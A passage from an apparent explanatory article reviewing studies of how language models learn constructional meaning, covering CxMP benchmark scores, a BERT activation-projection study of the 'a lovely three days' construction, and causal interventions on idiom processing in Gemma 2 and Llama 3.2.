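| Comparative correlative | The harder you work, the stronger you become. Lisa works harder than Emma | Lisa becomes stronger | 100% | Improve only at large sizes |
| Way-manner | Tom pushed his way into the room | He was moving | 98% | Go up and down |
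| Conative | Lisa kicked at the ball | It is unclear whether the ball was affected | 68% | Do not improve |
| Causative-with | Lisa covered Emma with a coat | Lisa provided the coat | 97% | Improve from about 1.4B |
| Ditransitive | Lisa bought Emma a gift | Emma received the gift | 100% | Improve from about 1.4B |
| Caused-motion | Lisa pulled Emma out of the water | Emma got moved | 97% | Improve from about 1.4B |
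| Resultative | Lisa pushed Emma awake | Emma became awake | 99% | Improve from about 1.4B |
| Intransitive-motion | Lisa ran into Emma | Lisa moved | 99% | Improve from about 1.4B |

Models trained on about as many words as a child encounters scored near chance. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still had trouble with some constructions. Training it to follow instructions raised its scores on the more ordinary constructions in the lower part of the table but lowered them for "let alone" and the comparative correlative.

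The result for "let alone" also bears on the dispute about test items. The larger Pythia models improved on these sentences even though Lisa and Emma are as arbitrary as red and black sunglasses. So arbitrary items don't make the task impossible for a language model, and the 2025 models probably failed more because of their size than because of the choice of items.

People often disagreed about the conative, so a model may fail on it because the test sentences are unclear. GPT-5 did well on most constructions, but a version of GPT-5 also wrote the examples, and Oba and Sugawara kept only those whose conclusion a language model had judged correct. That selection probably favours GPT-5.

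The researchers compared two OLMo 2 models' scores on CxMP and BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical minimal pairs. BLiMP scores reached about 80% after 50 billion tokens of training and then barely changed. CxMP scores were still rising when training ended, after 4 to 5 trillion tokens. Pythia 12B showed the same order, though CxMP also requires a model to connect two sentences, which may be hard in itself.

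Partway through training, the models seemed to rely on shortcuts. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", a model might correctly answer that Gianna provided the receipt, but also answer that Gianna received it. It might also name Gianna as the provider when the names were swapped. Such inconsistencies were rare at first, when the answers were close to random, became common as the scores rose, and then declined again. A model can therefore score well above 50% because it tends to pick a certain name or position, and only comparing the matched versions reveals this.

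Oba and Sugawara also replaced the content words with invented ones, so that only the construction could provide the meaning. In a 2006 experiment by Edward Kako, people could still interpret sentences like "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax." In all four constructions tested, Llama 3.1 70B did much worse with invented words than with real ones, but stayed slightly above chance. It seems to get some meaning from the construction alone and much more from the words. Oba and Sugawara did not test people on these sentences, so the size of the gap between people and the model is unknown.

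### Days as a unit of measurement

These experiments measure a model's predictions. In *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) looked for a construction's meaning in BERT's activations. They studied the AANN, as in "a boring five songs", which treats a group as a single quantity. "He played five boring songs, but in between he played one really good one" sounds fine. Replacing "five boring songs" with "a boring five songs" makes it sound wrong, because the five songs now form an uninterrupted unit. If BERT captures this difference, it should represent "songs" more like a unit of measurement in the AANN than in "five boring songs".

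To measure that, the researchers needed directions in activation space with known meanings. They took these directions from a collection of properties that people had listed for more than 4,000 words. Each word has a value for each of 3,981 properties, such as "measure", "animal" or "hot", depending on how many people listed that property for the word.

The next step was to collect up to 200 occurrences of each word from a British corpus and record BERT's activations in layer 8. For each word, the researchers grouped these activations into five clusters and averaged each one. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the properties $\hat{f}$ from an activation $h$:

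$$\hat{f} = Wh + c$$

Each row of $W$ is a direction for one property. The regression learned from averages over many sentences, but one can also apply it to a single word in a single sentence. The effect of the AANN on the property "measure" is then

$$w_{\text{measure}} \cdot (h_{\text{AANN}} - h_{\text{default}})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $w_{\text{measure}}$ is (0.2, 0.1) and that the activation of "days" is (0.7, 0.6) in "a lovely three days" and (0.3, 0.4) in "three lovely days". The first activation minus the second is (0.4, 0.2). The dot product of this difference with $w_{\text{measure}}$ is 0.10, so the value for "measure" is 0.10 higher in "a lovely three days".

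Chronis and colleagues first checked that the projection preserves differences in meaning. They compared the distances between words with a dictionary-based measure of how far apart the words' senses are. The correlation was 0.41 for both the projected words and the original activations. The regression could also partly predict the properties of words with two unrelated meanings, such as "hose" (for watering plants or for wearing), after training without those words.

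They then compared 1,000 pairs of sentences. The five properties that increased most in the AANN were "measure", "one", "green", "unit" and "grow". Those most associated with the default order were "animal", "leg", "child", "human" and "please". In "They consumed an ugly five meals", "meals" scored 0.18 for "measure" and 0.13 for "unit", compared with 0.05 and 0.04 in "They consumed five ugly meals". Meals are not normally a unit, so the increase must come from the context.

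Three of the top five properties fit the linguists' description remarkably well, given that there were thousands to choose from. Nobody has explained the other two, "green" and "grow". Chronis and colleagues acknowledge that, as with other probes, some of the effects may come from the regression rather than from BERT.

Another problem is that the two orders put different words next to the noun. In "a lovely three days" the noun follows a numeral, as in measurements like "three metres", while in "three lovely days" it follows an adjective. A numeral directly before a noun might make the noun look more like a unit in any construction. Testing "the lovely three days", which has the same order but is not an AANN, would separate the two explanations.

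The same method detected a shift in meaning in a very common pattern, where nouns looked more animate as subjects than as objects. This held even when the researchers swapped the two, as in "a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". So an activation can combine a word's own meaning with the meaning its position adds. But these are still correlations from one model. To show that BERT uses the AANN's meaning, researchers would need to change the activation of "days" along the "measure" direction and check whether predictions elsewhere in the sentence change.

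### Idioms

Researchers have run such interventions on idioms, the extreme case of phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from their parts. For example, "kick the bucket" means to die, which neither "kick" nor "bucket" suggests.

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, traced how Gemma 2 2B processes eight common idioms. He compared the model's activation at the end of "That was a piece of cake" with that at the end of "That was easy". By layer 4 their cosine similarity was about 0.6, while for variants such as "a slice of cake" it stayed below about 0.45. He then replaced parts of the computation with their values from the variants to find which parts the similarity depended on.

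A few attention heads recurred across idioms, and Gomes calls them "Idiom Heads". The clearest example is head 0 in layer 2. Replacing its contribution lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20 for six of the eight idioms, but had no notable effect on "a piece of cake" or "rocket science".

This head seems to respond to particular pairs of words rather than to a general property of being an idiom. An attention head compares a query vector from the current word with a key vector from each earlier word, and a larger dot product between the two means more attention to that earlier word. The table shows these dot products for the verbs and nouns of four idioms.

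| | kicked | hit | missed | faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bucket | **72** | 50 | 10 | 22 |
| sack | 14 | **81** | 25 | 44 |
| boat | 18 | 6 | **70** | 8 |
| music | 8 | 40 | 0 | **81** |

Every noun matches its own verb best. This is evidence against one shared direction for idioms, because "bucket" would then match "missed" nearly as well as it matches "kicked". But the matches are not always specific to the idiom. "Buckets" and "pail" match "kicked" with an average of 66, almost as well as "bucket" does, while "musical" and "songs" do not match "faced" at all. Gomes suggests that the other heads make up for this imprecision.

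Gomes measured similarity inside the network, so his results don't show whether these heads affect the output. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the output directly, mainly in Llama 3.2 1B. It used 245 idioms that also have a plausible literal meaning, in sentences like "He would kick the bucket because he was so". Continuing with "old" or "sick" suits the figurative meaning, while "angry" or "mad" suits the literal one. For each idiom, the researchers added up the probabilities of 20 continuations of each kind and measured how an intervention changed the totals.

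Some of the interventions copied activations from a paraphrase, either figurative ("He would die because…") or literal ("He would kick the container because…"). The values below are averages over idioms. Those in the last four rows are the largest changes in any layer.

| Intervention | Figurative | Literal |
|---|---|---|
| Replace layer 1 attention at the idiom with its average | −0.30 | +0.16 |
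| Copy early feed-forward outputs and 20 selected heads from the idiom into the literal paraphrase | +0.17 | −0.29 |
| Copy randomly chosen components instead | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Copy the figurative paraphrase at "because" | +0.17 | −0.09 |
| Copy the literal paraphrase at "because" | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| Copy the figurative paraphrase at the idiom, keeping "because" unchanged | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Copy the literal paraphrase at the idiom, keeping "because" unchanged | −0.10 | +0.10 |

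The first three rows are good evidence that early components retrieve the figurative meaning and that the output depends on them. Replacing the same components had less effect on the paraphrases, so the damage was not general. However, the effects varied widely between idioms. The standard deviation for the +0.17 in the second row was 0.49, so for many idioms the change must have been small or in the wrong direction. Oh and colleagues also appear to have selected the 20 heads using the same idioms as in this test.

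They interpret the last four rows as two competing routes, with the figurative meaning passing through "because" and the literal meaning going directly from the idiom to the final prediction. The evidence for this division is weaker. The two interventions at "because" had effects of similar size, which suggests that this position can carry either meaning. Copying the figurative paraphrase at the idiom had the larger effect, but that could be because "die" is a much clearer hint than "kick the container".

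Context affected the competition in the first few layers. Replacing the feed-forward outputs there lowered the figurative total by up to 0.62 after a sentence that supported the figurative meaning, and by up to 0.33 after one that supported the literal meaning, such as "The vending machine ate his coins". The model therefore still retrieved the idiom's meaning to some extent when the context had already ruled it out. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then shifted the prediction towards the literal meaning.

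Both studies are compatible with a model that stores the meanings of idioms much like those of long words and retrieves them once it has read the whole phrase. That would also fit the BabyLM models' poor results on idioms. The same mechanism couldn't produce the meaning of "let alone", which depends on the two things the speaker compares, or of the AANN, which has no fixed content words to look up.

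An interchange intervention could test whether a model has a feature for the meaning of "let alone". Researchers would learn a direction that separates "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" from the same sentence with "or" in place of "let alone". They would then swap the two sentences' values along that direction and measure the probabilities of "easier" and "harder" in the next sentence. The test would also have to include "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one", where the same swap should make "harder" more likely to describe lifting the tiny rock. This would rule out a direction that merely promotes "easier". Pythia 12B would be suitable because its predictions reflect the meaning in both kinds of sentence.
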